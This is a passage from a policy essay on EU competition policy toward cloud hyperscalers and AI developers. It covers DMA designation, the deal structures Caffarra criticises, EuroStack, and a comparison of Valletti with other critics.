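That is a fair demand, because a large supplier is not a gatekeeper if its customers can easily leave. *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, a statement from the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, argues that Amazon and Microsoft do lock customers in and competitors out. This is plausible for ordinary businesses, which face fees and technical obstacles when they switch. It is less true of a developer like Anthropic, which spreads its work across all three hyperscalers. According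 to TechSpot, Microsoft also complained that the Commission had overlooked Google's cloud business and its Gemini models. The complaint has some force because Google's cloud share has been growing, but it is an argument for looking at Google too. Valletti's approach would favour treating all three alike.

Amazon argues that another EU law, the Data Act, already covers cloud computing and that more rules could deter investment. The Data Act does make switching providers easier. The UK's approach is another alternative. According to Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act*, the UK authority got Amazon and Microsoft to lower their fees for taking data out and to work better with rival services, without designating either company. But the law firm credits the threat of designation, so the example also shows the value of having the power to designate.

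Designation might not help model developers much. The DMA's ban on favouring one's own products applies to rankings such as search results, and its duty to offer fair terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks. Neither clearly stops a cloud company from delivering new chips late to a developer whose model competes with its own. For foundation models, the Commission's third investigation, which is still under way, could matter more than the designations. It is looking at whether the DMA's duties, including those on bundling and one-sided contracts, suit cloud computing. The Commission may be able to update those duties without a new law, according to Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*.

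### AI assistants

Generative AI is not a core platform service in its own right under the DMA. The Commission considered whether to add it in its first review of the law, published in April 2026, but left the list of services unchanged, as Tech Policy Press reported. It thought two years of enforcement was too soon to change the law. According to Slaughter and May, some respondents wanted the existing rules applied more firmly, some wanted them extended to AI, and others thought AI was competitive enough to leave alone. The Commission promised to be especially vigilant because parts of the AI stack have economies of scale, network effects and vertical integration.

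The Commission can already act under the DMA when a gatekeeper builds AI into a designated service. It is checking whether the AI summaries in Google's search results comply with the DMA, and in January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must share search data with chatbot providers and open Android to other companies' AI services. Bruegel's *How is the Digital Markets Act supporting AI innovation in Europe?* (2026) explains that, to compete on Android, an assistant needs to respond to a gesture, see what is on the screen and act inside apps. The Commission is also using ordinary competition law against Meta, which excluded rival assistants from WhatsApp.

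These measures protect newer AI companies from established platforms, but they would not restrain a new company that became a platform itself, which is the danger Valletti's history of the internet suggests. The Commission is considering whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, which are already on the list, or whether to investigate adding a new category. ICLE warns in a white paper that a law designed around today's Big Tech could quickly become outdated as AI changes how people use digital services, though ICLE accepts that incumbents still control cloud computing, data and distribution.

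The numerical thresholds would be slow to catch such a newcomer. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, compared with about 11 million a year earlier. If the Commission classed it as a search engine, it would already be far above the threshold of 45 million users, but would not reach three full years above that level until the end of 2027 at the earliest. The DMA also lets the Commission act sooner, by designating a company that does not yet have an entrenched position but will foreseeably gain one soon, and imposing a limited set of duties on it. This is the DMA power closest to the early action Valletti called for in 2023. To use it, the Commission would have to make the kind of prediction that Gans thinks nobody can make reliably.

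## How do his views compare with those of Cristina Caffarra and other critics?

Cristina Caffarra's work on AI may answer Gans's objection that nobody can pick the next monopolist. In her view, an authority need not guess who will win, because it can see who controls the chips, computing and data today. She is the critic closest to Valletti. They co-wrote work on reverse killer acquisitions and ran the 2023 webinar together, where she told Gans that a wait-and-see approach had achieved "perfectly nothing", according to CEPR's transcript. She has since said far more about AI than Valletti has, and has moved far from his approach.

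### Deals that avoid merger review

Caffarra set out her argument in October 2024 in *Aggressively Weaponizing Scaled Assets to Lock In Absolute Advantage*, a chapter for the AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes concentrated power in AI. She argues that large technology companies learned from five years of closer scrutiny that buying a start-up outright was risky, so their lawyers design deals that give them no formal control. A company may take a share of a start-up's profits rather than its equity, or hire its staff and leave an empty shell.

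Her examples are three decisions that the CMA made in 2024. It found that the French developer Mistral had remained distinct from Microsoft, so there was no merger to review. Amazon had put $4 billion into Anthropic, but the CMA did not decide whether this gave it material influence, because the deal did not meet the thresholds for review. Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the two companies together did not supply 25% of any product or service in the UK. Caffarra accuses the agency of giving up. That is unfair in the Amazon case, since the CMA cannot waive thresholds set by law. The case is a better argument for changing the thresholds, because current turnover is a poor measure of a developer whose value lies in future products.

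The CMA had more freedom in the Inflection case. Microsoft paid $650 million in March 2024 to hire Inflection's key staff, including two founders. The CMA cleared the deal because it expected no material loss of competition in consumer chatbots or foundation models. The European Commission had planned to invite member states to refer the case to it, but dropped the plan after losing a court case over its powers in another merger, Illumina/GRAIL.

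Caffarra objects that market shares in a young industry will always look too small to worry about, and that similar reasoning let Facebook buy Instagram and WhatsApp. She is right to criticize the method, but Inflection is a weak example. It had raised $1.3 billion shortly before the deal, twice what Microsoft paid, and she calls the deal a significant climbdown. Inflection was probably not about to challenge Microsoft.

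### Her theory of harm, and how to test it

Caffarra's theory is that Big Tech companies combine their huge holdings of chips, computing and data with machine learning to occupy new markets before anyone else can. She calls this the "weaponization of scaled complements". Complements are things that are worth more together, such as computing power and an AI model. She says the strategy shuts out rivals, lets the owners extract more money later and gives them control over the direction of innovation. Antitrust economists usually want a model of exactly how power spreads from one market to another, but she thinks authorities should act without one.

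Her description also fits investment that helps customers. A hyperscaler that builds data centres ahead of everyone else is using scale that few can match, but it may also make computing cheaper. Gans told the webinar that heavy investment by incumbents excited him, whether they were investing because they saw an opportunity or because they feared competition. Caffarra would treat much of the same spending as evidence of harm. She accepts that this may single out Big Tech, but thinks the companies' past conduct justifies it. That conduct is a good reason to scrutinise them more closely, but an authority cannot tell from it which of their investments are harmful.

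An authority could ask whether a deal would be profitable if it did not weaken any rivals. Suppose a hyperscaler gives a developer computing that costs $1 billion to supply, on condition that the developer uses no other cloud. If the hyperscaler expects to earn $1.3 billion from the developer's business and from its stake in the company, the deal would be profitable without weakening rivals. If it expects only $800 million, it may be counting on weaker competition to make up the other $200 million. The authority could check the hyperscaler's internal forecasts to see which case applies. The test would miss some harmful deals, because an exclusive contract can be profitable in itself and still shut out rivals.

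Caffarra also makes the narrower claim that the large company gets advance notice of new features and products in exchange for money and cheap computing. This claim is easier to check, because contracts and emails would show whether the company gets that notice and whether competitors have to wait.

Her theory would look wrong if developers backed by hyperscalers became strong, independent competitors. The evidence so far is mixed, because Anthropic has reached the front of the field but still depends heavily on the hyperscalers. The Open Markets Institute, which shares many of Caffarra's concerns, says in *Open Markets Submits Review of the Digital Markets Act* that OpenAI and Anthropic have become so powerful that businesses almost depend on their models as infrastructure. Caffarra could reply that the hyperscalers profit from that success. But nothing could refute the theory if every start-up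 that failed counted as smothered by Big Tech and every one that succeeded counted as captured by it. To win a case against a deal, an authority would have to say in advance what the deal would change.

Predictability is another problem. The International Center for Law & Economics complains that the Commission's 2026 draft merger guidelines already rely too much on forward-looking, qualitative theories of harm, which leave firms unsure what they may do. Caffarra's theory is broader still. Like the Center, Valletti wants predictable rules, though his would stop many more mergers.

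### Two economists against the standard tests

Valletti told The Capitol Forum that he was "a very orthodox economist". Caffarra wants to discard many of the tools antitrust economists use, but the two agree more than this contrast suggests. In The Capitol Forum's *Antimonopoly and Shifts in the Global Antitrust Landscape* (2024), she dismisses two common merger tests as "snake oil". The first, GUPPI, estimates how strongly a merger would tempt a firm to raise prices. If 20% of the customers who abandon one product would switch to the other merging firm's product, which has the same price and earns a 40% margin, the index is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. The second, vertical arithmetic, compares what a firm loses by cutting off a customer with what it gains from that customer's clients. For example, a cloud company could use it to work out whether delivering chips late to a rival developer would be profitable.

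Valletti is nearly as scornful. He says that consultants' diversion ratios, such as the 20% in this example, have little bearing on reality. While at the Commission, he thought authorities could do better by adding innovation to the usual analysis of prices. The fight over the agrochemical mergers changed his mind, because each addition gave consultants something else to dispute. He now wants economics simple enough for a judge to use.

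Caffarra would prefer authorities to study the whole industry, including how fast it has consolidated. Her approach could catch a partnership that Valletti's structural presumption would miss. But it would also give a large company's economists a great deal to argue about, which Valletti is trying to avoid.

Caffarra ran the European competition practice of the consultancy CRA for 15 years and has worked on cases for and against Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, according to Lynn Parramore of the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Valletti names CRA among the consultancies that profit from defending mergers, and says he has done no consulting since he left the Commission.

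He also uses conventional research methods to study political power. A 2021 study he wrote with Bo Cowgill and Andrea Prat found that mergers between listed US companies led to a 30% rise in lobbying spending, according to Silicon Continent's *What Draghi gets wrong*. This measures one part of the political harm he fears from market power, though lobbying spending does not show how much influence the companies gained.

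Caffarra has been blunter about remedies for AI. In 2024 she said authorities should just say "don't" to Big Tech's investments in AI developers, because the developers could raise money from the stock market or other investors. Valletti's "make, don't buy" leaves room for contracts between large companies and start-ups. Anthropic's plan to go public shows that Caffarra's alternative can work for an established developer. But Anthropic reached that point with years of support from Amazon and Google, and a ban might have left it much smaller.

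### Caffarra's turn to EuroStack

In the same 2024 interview, Caffarra supported the DMA in principle but thought it would bring only marginal improvements and would not break up the platforms' power. She called the DMA a compendium of Europe's failed antitrust cases. She also asked why Europe was not building a "European stack" of digital infrastructure, perhaps under public ownership.

Six months later, she helped launch EuroStack at the European Parliament. Its goal is for Europeans to buy more of their chips, cloud computing, software and AI from European suppliers. Those suppliers' share of Europe's cloud market has fallen from 27% in 2017 to 15%, according to Tech Policy Press' *Europe tried to take control of its digital stack in 2025*.

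Her priorities then changed quickly. In October 2024 she warned that Big Tech would carry its market power into AI. By February 2025, in *What Should Europe's "Do Something!" Moment Mean for Competition?*, she called worry about future market power in strategic sectors a "rich-people's problem" that Europe could set aside for a while. She was also relaxed about the British merger of the mobile operators Vodafone and Three, provided the authority monitored the companies' promises to invest.

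She explains the change in *Again*, an essay in her newsletter Escape Forward. She still thinks Europe depends too heavily on American technology, but argues that restraining the American companies will not create European ones. New suppliers need customers, finance and a workable business model. She calls digital regulation "not a hill for Europe to die on" and points to the DMA's modest results. She also thinks European technology firms are too small for anyone to worry about their market power.

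That is reasonable for cloud companies with a combined 15% of the market. It is much less convincing for mobile operators, which compete in national markets with only a few suppliers. Valletti is wary of any merger between competitors, and he would probably not accept that concerns about market power can be left until later.

EuroStack's main demand is a "Buy European" rule for public bodies. In *Growth Imperative and Economic Outcomes vs Sacred Cows* (2026), Caffarra suggests directing 20–30% of public spending on IT services to European suppliers. EuroStack also tries to match private customers with European suppliers and to attract private investment. Caffarra no longer favours public ownership and insists that industry must lead. Francesca Bria, another advocate of EuroStack, describes it in *European Digital Independence* (2024) as a public-interest strategy. She thinks control of digital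 infrastructure also matters because American law could force cloud companies to hand over European data.

An earlier attempt shows how such a policy can fail. Gaia-X, a European cloud federation, concentrated on reducing foreign dependence and neglected sustainable business models, according to CERRE's *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness* (2025). Caffarra's insistence on paying customers is a sensible response. But a guaranteed share of public spending could keep weak suppliers in business, particularly if few European firms compete for the contracts.

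Valletti does not appear to have commented publicly on EuroStack. He shares the concern about dependence, and told The Capitol Forum in 2023 that relying on "a handful of American firms" was the opposite of resilience. His 2025 warning against subsidies for Big Tech is also compatible with EuroStack. But he argues that competition itself protects jobs and innovation, so he would probably resist setting aside concerns about market power while Europe builds its own digital infrastructure.

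### The direction of innovation

Daron Acemoglu is mainly concerned about what companies choose to invent. He said at the webinar that if Microsoft and Google controlled foundation models and made apps a little more expensive, it would be a pity but "not the end of the world". He worries more that they will develop AI to replace workers rather than to help electricians, teachers and nurses do more. He also expects AI to worsen misinformation and manipulation online.

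In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi explain how market power could affect these choices. A company that controls an ecosystem of linked products can hold back inventions that threaten its business and promote those that sustain it. Competition may therefore produce different inventions as well as more of them.

Competition need not produce better technologies. Gans pointed out that the worst offender in addictive social media may be TikTok, a new entrant. Acemoglu replied that the type of entry matters, since new companies selling cheaper coal would not help the climate. He supports antitrust, including break-ups, but calls it a blunt tool. He would add rules on data, incentives for socially useful technology and perhaps a tax on digital advertising. If Acemoglu is right, Valletti's policy could create a competitive market for foundation models without reducing the main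 harm. Valletti's work on agrochemical mergers dealt with how much firms innovate, which is easier for a competition authority to judge than whether an invention is good for society.

### Control without ownership

The economist Cecilia Rikap argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can control companies they do not own. In Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), she distinguishes a chokepoint, which gives a company control of one market, from a panopticon, which lets it observe a whole network and organise what others do. Nvidia has a chokepoint in chips. The three cloud companies have several chokepoints and can observe the most, because other companies rent software, models and computing through their clouds.

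This is a serious challenge to a policy that concentrates on acquisitions. But Rikap uses "control" very broadly. For example, she says the three companies produce about 90% of their AI research jointly with other organisations. Joint research can give a company influence, but universities may also take part for their own benefit. Evidence that a partner dropped a project or changed its design to please a cloud company would be more persuasive. OpenAI managed to loosen its contract with Microsoft, which suggests that a cloud company's control can weaken as its partner grows.

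Caffarra drew on Rikap's work for her own theory of harm, but they now differ over what to build. Rikap wants the public to have a say in how technology develops, while Caffarra thinks debates about governance are delaying European industry.

### The civil society proposals

In a submission to the Commission on generative AI, the AI Now Institute, the Open Markets Institute and six other groups make almost the same historical argument as Valletti. They say that regulators' hesitation let the platforms grow, and that waiting is riskier now because AI starts out more concentrated. They also propose a legal presumption against acquisitions by dominant firms, with the burden of proof on the buyer.

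Unlike Valletti, the groups apply these ideas directly to AI. EU merger law generally covers deals that give one company "decisive influence" over another, and the groups want it to cover smaller stakes and unusual partnerships too. Germany and Austria can already review some minority investments. The groups also want the Commission to have a market investigation tool, which would let it impose remedies across a sector without first proving that a particular firm broke the law. Together, these changes would close much of the gap that Valletti's approach leaves for partnerships.

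| Critic | Main diagnosis | Preferred tool | View of the DMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valletti | Authorities waited while platforms gained market power | Presumption against mergers by very large firms | Its thresholds are a useful model |
| Caffarra | Big Tech uses its scale to occupy AI markets | First tougher antitrust, now European industrial policy | Right in principle, modest in effect |
| Acemoglu | Innovation is heading in the wrong direction | Antitrust, taxes, incentives and data rules | |
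| Rikap | Cloud companies control firms they do not own | Technological sovereignty based on democratic choice | |
| Open Markets Institute, AI Now and allies | A few firms control the inputs and routes to users | Stronger merger control, market investigations and DMA duties | Needs to cover cloud computing and foundation models |

In its later submission to the DMA review, the Open Markets Institute asked the Commission to designate all three hyperscalers and the companies behind major chatbots. It also asked for an investigation into adding foundation models to the list of core platform services. It accepts that parts of the DMA fit cloud computing and AI poorly, and expects both to need their own rules.

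The case for acting is stronger in cloud computing than in foundation models, because foundation models are more contestable for now. But model developers can also gain power over companies that build on their models, for instance by keeping the best features for their own apps. Duties on data portability and interoperability could help customers switch, provided they do not cost smaller developers more than they cost the leaders.
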